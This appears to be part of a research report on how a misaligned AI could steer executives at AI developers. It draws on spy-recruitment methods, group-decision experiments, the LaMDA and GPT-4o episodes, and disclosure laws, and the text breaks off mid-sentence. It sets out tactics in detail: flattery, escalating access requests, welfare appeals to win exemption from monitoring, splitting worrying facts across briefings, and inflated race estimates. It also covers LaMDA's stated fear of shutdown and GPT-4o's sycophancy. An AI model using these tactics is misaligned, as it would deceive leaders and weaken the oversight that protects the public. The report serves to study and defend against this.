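Flattery can affect any leader, but some may be overconfident by temperament. Temperament is hard to measure in chief executives because few will take a personality test. In a 2007 study, the management scholars Arijit Chatterjee and Donald Hambrick instead inferred narcissism from public signs, including the size of a chief executive's photograph in the annual report and how often the person said "I" in interviews. They linked narcissism to bold moves, frequent changes of strategy, and big wins and losses, but not to better or worse results on average.

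The economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate classified chief executives as overconfident if they held on to their own stock options in their companies long after a cautious person would have cashed them in. They found that these executives were more likely to buy other companies, including in deals that investors disliked.

Both methods have obvious weaknesses. A designer may have chosen the size of the photograph, and a chief executive might keep options to reassure investors or because the company has good prospects. The measures can still be useful across hundreds of companies, where many such errors average out, but they are much less useful for judging one person. None of these studies diagnoses anyone who runs a frontier AI developer, and anyone who tried to do so from interviews and social media posts would mostly be guessing.

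Chatterjee and Hambrick found that narcissistic leaders changed strategy often, while Park and colleagues found that flattered leaders were slow to change a failing strategy. The two findings are compatible, because a leader can enjoy launching bold plans and still hate to admit that a plan has failed. Park and colleagues' results did not change when they controlled for Chatterjee and Hambrick's measure of narcissism. So flattery seems to matter even for leaders who aren't unusually narcissistic, and a company can't rule out the problem by hiring someone modest.

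A misaligned AI might be able to steer a narcissistic leader well with praise, or by proposing a spectacular project that required giving AI agents more freedom. But a leader who changes plans often may also change AI systems often, and may not want to share credit with any adviser, including an AI.

### Chief executives with more authority

A leader's overconfidence matters less if colleagues can overrule the leader. In a 2005 study of large American companies, the economists Renée Adams, Heitor Almeida and Daniel Ferreira found that results varied more where the chief executive had more power over decisions. They judged power by signs such as whether the chief executive had founded the company or held several top titles. Their explanation is that a group has to compromise, which rules out some of the best decisions as well as the worst. Founders may also tend to run companies in riskier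 businesses, which could explain part of the pattern.

Greater variability doesn't mean worse results, and shareholders in ordinary companies like these can offset losses in one with gains in another. People outside the company can't offset the harm from a dangerous model in this way, so a larger chance of an extreme mistake matters more at an AI developer, even if good decisions are also more common.

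A simple model shows how a group reduces mistakes, and how relying on a shared AI adviser could undo this. Suppose each of n people estimates a model's risk with a typical error of s, and the group uses the average. If r is the correlation between any two people's errors, the typical error of the average is

s × √(r + (1 − r)/n).

If five people each typically err by 10 points and their errors are uncorrelated, the average of their estimates typically errs by about 4.5 points. If all five read the same AI's summary of the tests and their errors become correlated at 0.8, that rises to about 9.2 points, almost as bad as having one person decide. A deliberate slant would be worse still, because if the summary makes all five underestimate the risk by 6 points, averaging removes none of that error.

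## Case histories: ambition, grievance and attachment

Surveys and experiments can show how leaders behave on average, but a misaligned AI might need only one leader willing to act for it. Many insiders have served other outside interests, and spies are the best documented. A smaller, newer group of people took an AI system's side against the company that built it.

### Why people spy

According to *The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney, 2014), the MICE list of motives (money, ideology, coercion and ego) seems to have first appeared in print in a 1988 memoir by Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who had defected to the United States. Money includes need as well as greed. Ideology can be any cause that a person puts before their employer, and coercion usually means blackmail. Ego covers the wish to feel important, and intelligence officers often add revenge to it, because someone passed over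 for promotion may want to hurt the organisation responsible.

Burkett argued in *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal, that MICE has outlived its usefulness because it teaches recruiters to find a weakness and use it for control. A recruiter who assumes that an agent only wants money may treat a committed agent as hired help. Coercion is worse, because people who spy under threat tend to be resentful and do just enough to avoid punishment. If executives react similarly, blackmail would be a poor way for an AI to get months of cooperation, though it might still stop a single decision.

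Burkett's alternative, RASCLS, takes six principles from the psychologist Robert Cialdini: reciprocation, authority, scarcity, commitment and consistency, liking, and social proof. A recruiter does someone a small favour, such as helping with a visa, and the person feels obliged to return it. The recruiter then asks for something trivial, classically an internal telephone directory. After handing that over, the person can agree to a larger request and still feel consistent. Meanwhile, the two become friends, and ideally the agent comes to see the handler as perhaps the only person who truly understands him. Burkett thinks Pyotr Popov, a Soviet officer, spied for the CIA partly because his American handler reminded him of his older brother.

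An AI adviser could do much of this during its ordinary work. It routinely does favours, and a chief executive may already tell it things that no colleague hears. Burkett supports RASCLS with anecdotes and with experiments on everyday persuasion, so it is unclear how much better RASCLS explains spying than MICE does.

### The motives of 209 Americans

In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, a study for the US Defense Department, Herbig (2017) used published sources to classify the motives of 209 people who committed espionage-related offences. She recorded each person's main motive and any lesser ones. The table combines her figures for three periods.

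| Motive | Main motive | Present at all |
|---|---:|---:|
| Money | 49% | 65% |
| Divided loyalties (commitment to another country or cause) | 25% | 31% |
| Disgruntlement (resentment, usually about work) | 13% | 28% |
| Ingratiation (wanting to please someone) | 9% | 19% |
| Coercion | 2% | 5% |
| Recognition or ego | 1% | 13% |
| Thrills | 1% | 12% |

Only 11 people spied purely out of disgruntlement, but it played some part in 59 cases. In more than half of those 59, something else was the main motive. A grievance seems to work mostly by making another offer more attractive. Similarly, an executive with a grievance needs less assurance that a promise will be kept before accepting an alliance.

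The desire for recognition contributed to 27% of the cases that began after 1989, compared with 6% of earlier ones. Fuller sources may explain some of that increase, since Herbig found an average of 2.0 motives per person in the latest period and 1.5 in the earliest. The latest group also includes more leakers, who may differ from people who sell secrets. Herbig acknowledges that ranking motives is subjective and that spies, once caught, tend to describe their own motives favorably.

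She also looked for crises in the spies' lives. Often a personal problem built up for months before an event prompted the person to act. A third of the 209 reportedly had trouble with debt, and about a tenth had marital problems. For 16 people the immediate trigger was a financial crisis, and for another 16 it was a conflict at work or with another person. These figures are probably too low, because the sources often lack this information. They also have no comparison group, and plenty of people fall into debt or quarrel with their boss without betraying anyone. After one notorious case, the CIA surveyed 1,790 randomly selected employees to establish a baseline, according to *Psychology of Espionage*, an article on the agency's website.

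### Ego, ambition and a false flag

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985 wanting $50,000 to pay his debts. He planned a single exchange involving people he suspected were double agents. In Burkett's account, Victor Cherkashin, the KGB officer who received him, paid the money and made no threats. Cherkashin told Ames that the KGB's one concern was his safety, then pointed out that it couldn't protect him without knowing who might inform on him. Ames wrote down the names of nearly all the CIA's agents in the Soviet Union.

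Ames eventually received an estimated $2.7 million, but he later said that he had cared less about what the money could buy than about "what it said about me", that he "was not a failure". Charney, a psychiatrist, interviewed three other spies who had wanted money and concluded that the underlying motive was usually fear of failure. Three interviews are a small sample, and Ames was explaining himself after the fact. If Ames and Charney are right, wealth offers less protection against steering than it seems to. A billionaire founder whose company has fallen behind its rivals could also feel like a failure, and an AI could offer a way to catch up.

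An AI could use Cherkashin's argument too. If it had helped a chief executive hide something from the board, it could then say that keeping the secret required access to the security team's messages, or a list of the people who had been asking questions. Granting either request would protect the executive and give the AI more power, and the executive would not have to trust any promise about the future.

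Ambition mattered more in the case of Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst who hoped to become a well-paid consultant. In 2006 he met Tai Shen Kuo, a businessman who paid for trips to Las Vegas and offered him a partnership in a defence firm in Taiwan. Bergersen gave Kuo secret information about Taiwan's defences, knowing that he could go to prison but believing that the information would go to Taiwan. Kuo sent it to China. Intelligence officers call this kind of deception a false flag. Similarly, a chief executive could bend the rules with an AI's help to beat a competitor, without realising that the AI benefited most.

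### How far executives resemble spies

Most of the people in Herbig's study had access to secrets but little power over policy, and few executives at a frontier developer are likely to share their money troubles. But senior people can also betray their institutions. Kim Philby, once a candidate to lead Britain's foreign intelligence service, spied for the Soviet Union for decades out of conviction and without pay.

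Spies also dealt with other humans, but many volunteered rather than being recruited, including 60% of those who began after 1989. *Psychology of Espionage* explains spying as a combination of personality, crisis and opportunity, and opportunity includes finding a customer who seems safe and rewarding. Ames had to walk into an embassy to find one, whereas an executive's AI adviser is already open on the executive's screen. If the executive makes the first improper request, the AI avoids much of the risk of proposing an alliance.

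The study can include only spies who were discovered, which probably exaggerates the importance of money. People who spy for cash tend to spend it, and 21% of Herbig's cases showed unexplained affluence. Ames drove a $40,000 Jaguar to work on a salary of less than $70,000. An executive who received influence or a lead over competitors would just look successful.

### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

In autumn 2021, Blake Lemoine, who worked in Google's Responsible AI group, began testing the company's chatbot system, LaMDA, for discriminatory language. Tiku (2022) reported in the Washington Post article *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* that LaMDA started to talk about its rights during conversations about religion. Lemoine objected to Isaac Asimov's rule that robots should protect themselves only when this doesn't conflict with human orders or safety, because it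 made robots sound like slaves. LaMDA asked whether a butler is a slave. Lemoine answered that butlers get paid, and LaMDA replied that it needed no money because it was an AI. He called this apparent self-awareness "the thing that led me down the rabbit hole".

In April 2022 Lemoine sent senior executives a document called "Is LaMDA Sentient?" In it, LaMDA described a deep fear of being turned off. Vice president Blaise Aguera y Arcas and Google's head of responsible innovation looked into his claims and rejected them. Lemoine spoke to a representative of a congressional committee and invited a lawyer to his home to talk to LaMDA. *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022) reported that he insisted LaMDA had asked for the lawyer and chosen to retain him. Google put Lemoine on leave in June for breaking its confidentiality policy. It fired him in July and called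 his claims "wholly unfounded", according to *Google Fires Engineer Who Claimed Artificial Intelligence Technology was Sentient* (Red Herring, 2022).

There is no sign that LaMDA planned to recruit Lemoine. When Tiku asked whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine explained that she had never treated it like a person, so it had assumed she wanted a robot. This explanation undermines his own evidence, because LaMDA may also have been telling him what he wanted to hear. In an exchange reproduced in a blog post by the philosophers Curtis and Savulescu, Lemoine told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. LaMDA agreed. Something close to sycophancy may have been enough to make Lemoine risk his job for it.

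Lemoine changed no important decision at Google, as far as anyone knows. He had no authority over LaMDA, and colleagues could read his transcripts and disagree. Senior staff can form a similar impression. Aguera y Arcas, who had rejected Lemoine's claims, wrote in the *Economist* that he had "felt the ground shift under my feet" and increasingly felt he was talking to something intelligent. A chief executive who shared Lemoine's conviction could have ordered the experiments on LaMDA to stop, and the sceptics would have had to argue with their employer.

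### How GPT-4o's users influenced OpenAI

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Along with other changes, this probably weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

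Some of OpenAI's expert testers had warned that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good and the users in a small trial liked the update, so the company released it, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It began withdrawing the update on April 28.

The trial was a poor test because people tend to like flattery. The model's flattery therefore helped it get released, even if it never flattered the people who made that decision. A misaligned AI that understood how its developer judged new models could do this deliberately. OpenAI corrected the mistake within days, helped by early reports from users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said 500 million people used the product each week. If a model gave slanted advice to a single executive, nobody would send such reports.

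That August, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and the company restored GPT-4o within a week, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) reported. These users wanted the familiar model, not specifically the version OpenAI had withdrawn in April. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology. In the same post, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, he admitted that suddenly removing models people relied on for work had been a mistake.

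A misaligned AI would have reason to influence whether a model is retired, and in this case users reversed that decision without any authority inside the company. OpenAI had ordinary commercial reasons to listen to paying customers, and GPT-4o is not known to have encouraged the protest. The users' influence also had limits, since OpenAI later announced that it would retire GPT-4o on February 13, 2026, when only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it daily. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that the company was determined to go ahead despite renewed protests.

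### A chief executive's takeover plan

Court records describe how a chief executive acted on a chatbot's advice. Krafton, a games publisher, bought the studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 and later faced a bonus payment of up to $250 million. Fortune (2026) reported that Krafton's chief executive feared he had agreed to a "pushover" contract and asked ChatGPT for a strategy to take over the studio. He had already been warned on Slack that firing people for cause might not cancel the bonus and could lead to a lawsuit, according to Information Age's *CEO's devious ChatGPT scheme falls apart in court*. ChatGPT's suggestions included restricting access to the studio's publishing rights and code, and Krafton followed most of its recommendations.

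eDiscovery Today's *ChatGPT's Recommendations Key in Defendant's Strategy to Take Over Plaintiff Company* (2026) reported that in March 2026 a Delaware judge ordered Krafton to reinstate the studio's chief executive and extended the period for earning the bonus. Krafton's chief executive chose the goal and ChatGPT helped him pursue it, so this was not steering. But he had a grievance, disregarded his own lawyers and had an assistant that would supply a plan, and those conditions would also help a misaligned AI.

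The court could reconstruct the plan partly because his conversations with ChatGPT survived. *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies*, a summary of the case by the law firm Sidley, warns that executives' prompts may become evidence. In response, some executives may seek better legal advice, and others may use an AI that keeps no records.

Claims that executives suffer from "AI psychosis" have much weaker support. In July 2025, Futurism described posts in which an investor in OpenAI claimed that a "system" had harmed more than 7,000 people. The posts are real, but he did not respond to a request for comment, and any diagnosis by outsiders is opinion. Nothing connects the posts to a decision at OpenAI.

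### Attachment, belief and self-interest

A chief executive might delay a model's retirement out of attachment, a belief that the model has moral status, or self-interest. An attached leader wants this particular model and may dislike a better successor, as some GPT-4o users disliked the newer models. A leader who believes AI systems can suffer would want good treatment for the successor too, and might make personal sacrifices to secure it. A self-interested leader will abandon the old model once another is more useful.

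People can have several of these motives at once. Lemoine called for experiments on LaMDA's possible consciousness, but he also wrote "I miss you" to it on his blog, according to Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022). Asking what alternatives a leader would accept can help distinguish the motives. Storing the model's weights safely might satisfy someone worried about its welfare, but it would do little for someone who missed talking to the model or needed its help against a rival.

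### Appeals to AI welfare

The experts who disagreed with Lemoine gave strong reasons to distrust a chatbot's claims about its own feelings. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus compared Lemoine's impression to seeing a face in the moon, and the linguist Emily Bender told Tiku that people had not learned to stop imagining a mind behind machine-generated words. Their arguments don't prove that no AI could have feelings, and current models are far more capable than LaMDA was. A chief executive could reasonably think there is some chance that the company's models can suffer, and want to take precautions.

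A misaligned AI could exploit a leader's concern for its welfare by asking for precautions that also weaken oversight. *The Curious Case of LaMDA, the AI that Claimed to Be Sentient* (Story, 2022) recounts Lemoine's claim that LaMDA wanted researchers to seek its consent before experimenting on it. This is a decent request if the model can suffer, but granting it would give a misaligned model a veto over tests that might expose it. The same model could be both misaligned and able to suffer, and the wording of the request would not help a leader determine whether it is either.

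A company can still consider what each concession would give the AI. Storing a retired model's weights securely costs little and gives the model almost no influence. An exemption from monitoring or retraining gives it a lot of influence, so the company should demand evidence that doesn't come from the model before granting one. It also helps to involve people who haven't spent months talking to the model. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, read a shortened version of Lemoine's document and saw a computer program, not a person.

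Dismissing every such appeal as manipulation would also be risky, because the company might mistreat a model that can suffer or drive away employees who raise the question in good faith. Lemoine said that when he pressed Google's executives about whether LaMDA had a soul, a vice president laughed at him. Being laughed at gives an employee who already believes the AI a grievance as well, and more reason to take its case outside the company.

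## Group research: secrecy and small decision circles

Secrecy limits who sees an AI's advice and who knows enough to doubt it. Lemoine's colleagues could read his conversations with LaMDA and tell him he was wrong, but a chief executive who consults an AI about a secret project may have nobody who can do the same.

Suppose a company is about to start using a new model internally. The evaluation team knows that the model behaved better when it seemed to recognise a test. The security team knows that one of the model's agents asked for passwords it didn't need. The training team knows that a flaw in the rewards went unnoticed for a month. Each fact has an innocent explanation, and the teams aren't allowed to discuss their work with each other. An older AI system drafts all three teams' weekly reports and summarises them for the chief executive, so it may be the only participant with all three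 facts.

An AI in that position largely controls what each part of the company learns about the rest. The chief executive depends on it for an overview that no employee could give, and a manager would have to break the rules to check its account with another team. An honest AI would be very useful there because it could point out that the three facts are connected. A company might reasonably grant the access for that reason, without having learned anything about the AI's aims.

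### Facts that only one member knows

A group can hold all the facts it needs and still choose badly. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to pick the best of three fictional candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good qualities, the other two had four each, and all three had four faults each. In some groups, every member read all the information about the candidates. In the others, each member saw only two of A's good qualities but all four of A's faults. In one version, each member also saw all of B's good qualities and just one of B's faults. Together, the four members still had all the information, and the researchers had warned them that others in the group might know things they didn't.

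Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups with split information. In the version that favoured B, support for B rose from 61% of members before the discussion to 75% afterwards. After the discussion, members remembered more of the winner's good points, most of which they had read beforehand. In each of the seven groups with split information that chose A, at least two members had preferred A from the start.

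Part of the explanation is probability. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact that all four group members know will come up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), compared with 30% for a fact that only one of them knows. Stasser and Titus argue that people also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer.

An AI that prepares briefings could create this situation on purpose. Suppose there are four reassuring facts about a new model and eight worrying ones. The AI gives every committee member all four reassuring facts, plus two worrying ones that no other member gets. Each person sees four reasons to approve the model and two to wait. If each member again has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, the committee would on average discuss 3.0 reassuring facts and 2.4 worrying ones, although there are twice as many worrying ones. It would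 be hard to accuse the AI of hiding anything, since it passed every fact to someone. In a compartmentalized company, it could even say it was following the rules.

Later studies support the basic finding. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 experiments of this type. Groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when information was split among members than when everyone had all of it. Larger groups talked longer and spent more of the discussion on what everyone already knew, but did not necessarily make better decisions.

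A more promising approach is to get the unshared facts into the discussion. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had groups of three work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The quality of their decisions depended only on how much unshared information they discussed. Before a meeting, a committee could therefore ask each member to write down whatever the others might not know.

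Disagreement might help too. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues studied 135 groups of three and found that groups decided better when members began with different preferences. Stasser and Titus had found no such benefit when they divided members between two weaker candidates, so the benefit may depend on the circumstances.

The students in the 1985 experiment had nothing at stake. A release committee can adjourn, ask staff for missing facts and reread the test results. Secrecy rules make some of these steps harder, and a committee in a hurry may skip them.

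### Twelve readers of one summary

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how many people a company needs to catch bad advice. If each person independently has a 30% chance of noticing that an AI's recommendation is bad, the chance that at least one of n people notices is 1 − 0.7ⁿ, which is 66% for three people and 99% for twelve.

Those figures assume that each person has some independent access to the facts. If all twelve instead rely on one AI summary that hides the relevant facts 80% of the time, they can notice only in the other 20% of cases. Their overall chance of noticing is then 0.2 × 0.99, or about 20%.

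| Who sees the advice | Chance that someone notices |
|---|---:|
| Three people with their own sources | 66% |
| Twelve people with their own sources | 99% |
| Three people who rely on the summary | 13% |
| Twelve people who rely on the summary | 20% |
| Twelve people, three of whom read the original results | 72% |

Adding nine people who read the same summary raises the chance by only about seven points. Letting three of the twelve read the original results raises it by more than fifty points. A company that has to keep a decision secret may therefore do better with a small group that has full access to the evidence than with a large group that gets a briefing.

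The inputs are invented, and colleagues are never fully independent, because they share incentives and a boss. But assuming independence can also make a group look worse than it is. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three people judging a suspect, who all know the same two incriminating facts and each know a different exonerating one. Each would vote guilty alone, but if they pool what they know, the evidence favours the suspect three to two. Rules against comparing notes prevent people from catching mistakes like this, which none of them could catch alone.

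A larger decision circle also gives a misaligned AI more potential allies, though an ally in a large group has more colleagues to hide from and probably less power to act alone.

### The Bay of Pigs and groupthink

In April 1961, about 1,400 CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs, and Cuban forces defeated them within three days. The psychologist Irving Janis used the planning of the invasion as a leading example of groupthink, a term he introduced in 1972 for close-knit groups' tendency to value agreement over examining the alternatives critically. Arthur Schlesinger, a White House aide, fits this account well. He opposed the plan in private memos but said little in meetings, and in his memoir, *A Thousand Days*, he reproached himself for saying so little.

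Secrecy may explain at least as much. The CIA officers who designed the operation also told President Kennedy how likely it was to work. They didn't consult the agency's own intelligence analysts, and the secretary of state wouldn't let his department's intelligence staff study the plan. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that an earlier version had a "fair" chance of success. The general who led their review later said he had meant about 30%, but the word sounded encouraging to people who saw only the report. The secrecy kept American intelligence experts from assessing the plan, but newspapers still wrote about the exiles' training, and Fidel Castro expected an invasion.

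Evidence for groupthink as a general theory is disputed. *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* notes that the idea received a lot of attention from textbook writers but surprisingly little empirical research, and that views of it often contradict one another. Janis also knew how each case had ended when he judged the group's deliberations, which makes it easy to find fault with the process when the result was bad.

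The experiments on split information are firmer evidence, and they don't depend on anyone being afraid to speak. Many of the people who knew enough to object to the invasion were not in the room. Frank debate among five people who have read the same AI briefing can't recover a fact that the briefing left out, so a chief executive who worries about groupthink needs to do more than encourage debate.

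### Models that outsiders don't know about

A company can also keep a model's existence secret. Stix and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research expected the most advanced models to appear first inside the companies that built them, and perhaps to stay there. In April 2025, they argued that a company whose AI could automate its own research might release less to the public, because keeping the best model would help it pull further ahead. They also found that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent.

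An unreleased model has no outside users to report its faults, the way GPT-4o's users reported its flattery, and the employees who use it might enjoy being flattered. Outside researchers can't test an unannounced model, and a board may not think to ask about one.

Stix and colleagues recommend that companies extend their safety policies to internal use and test models for scheming (covertly pursuing misaligned goals) before staff use them. A dedicated team and an oversight board would supervise decisions about internal use. The company would write an internal report on each model's capabilities and safeguards and share it with selected employees and government agencies. This would give people outside the chief executive's circle their own information about the model, as long as the model didn't write the report itself.

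They also want companies to limit who can use the most powerful models. This would make theft and misuse harder, but fewer people would know a model well enough to recognise odd advice. A company could reduce the problem by restricting the AI's access as well. For example, if the evaluation team's files are too sensitive for the security team, the AI that writes the security team's reports may not need them either.

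Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, makes a broader case against secret development in his April 2025 essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He argues that secretly building AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task would increase both the risk of losing control of it and the risk that a few people would gain too much power. He once thought that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder. He now expects them to race as hard as they can anyway, and expects the Chinese government to find out what American companies are doing. He notes that the Soviet Union found out about the Manhattan Project even though it was kept secret from Congress.

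This is more convincing about foreign governments than about American competitors, which probably don't spy on each other as intensively. Those competitors might learn from an announcement that an approach works and is worth copying. Kokotajlo's argument also leaves open how much the public would need to know. Reporting a new model's capabilities and test results helps competitors much less than explaining how the company trained it.

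### What companies have reason to hide

Some secrets are worth keeping, such as a model's weights, which a thief could use to run the model without the developer's safeguards. When the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez asked Kokotajlo whether China might steal the weights from a leading American company, he called it "quite plausible" and said the two countries were constantly hacking each other. His answer is consistent with his case for openness, since a company can guard the weights while telling people that the model exists.

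Findings can be dangerous too. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, points out that models have already found and exploited previously unknown software flaws. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that they had restricted access to weaknesses they had discovered in cryptography. Publishing the details at once could have helped attackers before anyone could replace the affected systems.

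But the companies had told the US government about the weaknesses. A company can keep something from the public without keeping it from all outsiders. Secrecy helps a misaligned AI most when it hides the evidence behind a leader's decisions and the advice the leader received. A few cleared outsiders could examine both without learning how to copy the model.

### Laws on disclosure

Governments have begun to require some disclosure. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. According to METR (2026), a research organisation that compared the laws, the EU AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

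| Law | Does it reach internal use? | Protection for whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes, through confidential summaries to the state | Strongest for staff who manage serious risks |
| RAISE Act | Yes, through similar summaries | No section devoted to it |
| EU AI Act | Uncertain for models that never go on sale | Enforceable where EU law governs the employment contract |

SB 53's main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each company must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks. Each violation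 carries a penalty of up to $1 million, which is a small sum for a frontier developer.

The public doesn't see these summaries. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, lawmakers amended SB 53 to replace public disclosure of internal risk assessments with confidential summaries to the state. They also lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer doesn't have to publish the required report on a new model while only the developer uses it. In an earlier review of more than 20 enacted and proposed laws, Stix and colleagues found that most definitions of the word could be read more broadly.

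SB 53 does address some AI deception. A company has 15 days to report a model that deceives it to subvert its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. The company might well have to report an AI that lied to the chief executive to get its monitoring reduced, but probably not one that persuaded the chief executive with accurate arguments. An alliance between the AI and the leader is harder to classify, because the leader knows what the AI is doing but the rest of the company doesn't.

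The deadline runs from the day the company discovers the incident, which a successfully deceived leader has not done. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. A chief executive who passed on an AI's misleading account with no reason to doubt it would probably not have broken any rule. Since the state receives a summary from the company, an AI that slants the company's assessment may also mislead the state.

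New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 with amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53 (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*). Like SB 53, the act requires summaries of internal risk assessments every three months, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, but it allows 72 hours to report an incident instead of SB 53's 15 days. In November 2026, EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* reported that the state had set up an enforcement team and opened registration for large developers.

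Illinois has passed a similar law that will require yearly independent audits starting in 2028. METR notes that the auditors will check whether a company followed its procedures, not whether its models are safe. They will also assess the company's internal controls, so they might notice if only an AI had read the original test results. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the federal government has actively resisted state regulation of frontier AI, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

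The EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A model that a company plans to sell in Europe may still be covered during development. The definition more clearly excludes a model that the company keeps for its own research and never sells, the situation that worried Stix and colleagues. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed, lists harmful manipulation among the risks to assess, but SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention it.

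### Who may speak up

Disclosure duties depend on the company knowing what happened and reporting it. Whistleblowers can report problems when a leader has been deceived or has something to hide. In June 2024, a group of current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that AI companies had strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

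SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out anyone whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. A warning could therefore reach the board without the chief executive's permission. But if the report accuses only the AI, a chief executive whom the AI has been steering will also receive a copy.

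The people most likely to notice steering may not have this whistleblower protection. A chief of staff might see that the chief executive has stopped calling the head of safety and now takes every question to an AI, but a chief of staff doesn't usually manage safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and removed contractors' protection altogether. Other employees in California can still report suspected violations of the law under older rules, but taking bad advice from an AI isn't a violation.

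None of the ten section titles in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) mentions whistleblowers, so employees in New York may have to rely on general employment law. Illinois could offer broader protection. According to METR, the state's law bars retaliation for good-faith reports of violations without specifying who may receive them, so it might cover reports to journalists. Companies that signed the EU code have promised not to retaliate against staff who give the authorities information about systemic risks, and the EU's AI Office accepts reports online.

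Even employees with strong whistleblower protections need to know enough to make a report. Under SB 53, an employee who warns the authorities of a danger needs reasonable cause to believe that it is specific and substantial. A security engineer who knows only that an agent asked for unnecessary passwords would struggle to meet that standard, as would an evaluator who knows only that the model behaved better during tests. They might meet it together, but not if company rules forbid them to discuss what they saw. As AI systems take over more of the work, fewer people may see any evidence at all.

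## Race pressure and threats to the company

AI companies hide their progress from each other, so a chief executive rarely knows how close the nearest rival is. An AI adviser that has read everything the company knows about its competitors may have the best available estimate. A misaligned adviser could use that position to argue that a rival will build more powerful AI first if the company waits, an argument leaders already find hard to resist.

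### Why the argument works

The argument that rivals are close behind is often true. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely lead Chinese models by more than 6 to 12 months. An AI that repeats this argument sounds like the company's own staff. The claim is hard to check because the evidence is inside another company. A leader who waits for proof will get it when the rival releases its model, which is too late.

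Race pressure also makes caution look like the dangerous choice. Suppose six more weeks of testing would cut the chance of a serious failure from 10% to 6%, and falling behind a rival would be half as bad as a serious failure. Waiting then makes sense only if the chance of falling behind in those six weeks is below 8%. An AI adviser could therefore lead the company to release instead of wait by estimating that chance at 12% rather than 5%, and few people there could tell which estimate was better.

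Careful people also argue in good faith that pausing AI development can be dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its framework for managing catastrophic risks, warns that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the world could become less safe because the least careful companies would set the pace. A chief executive who has approved that policy is unlikely to be suspicious when an AI uses the same argument against delaying next month's release.

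### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) uses a simple model to examine how competition between teams building AI affects safety. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

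A team values its own working AI at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leading team is ahead by Δ. If it chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a level below s − Δ, so winning would be worth slightly less than s − Δ to the runner-up. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). Overtaking therefore pays only if

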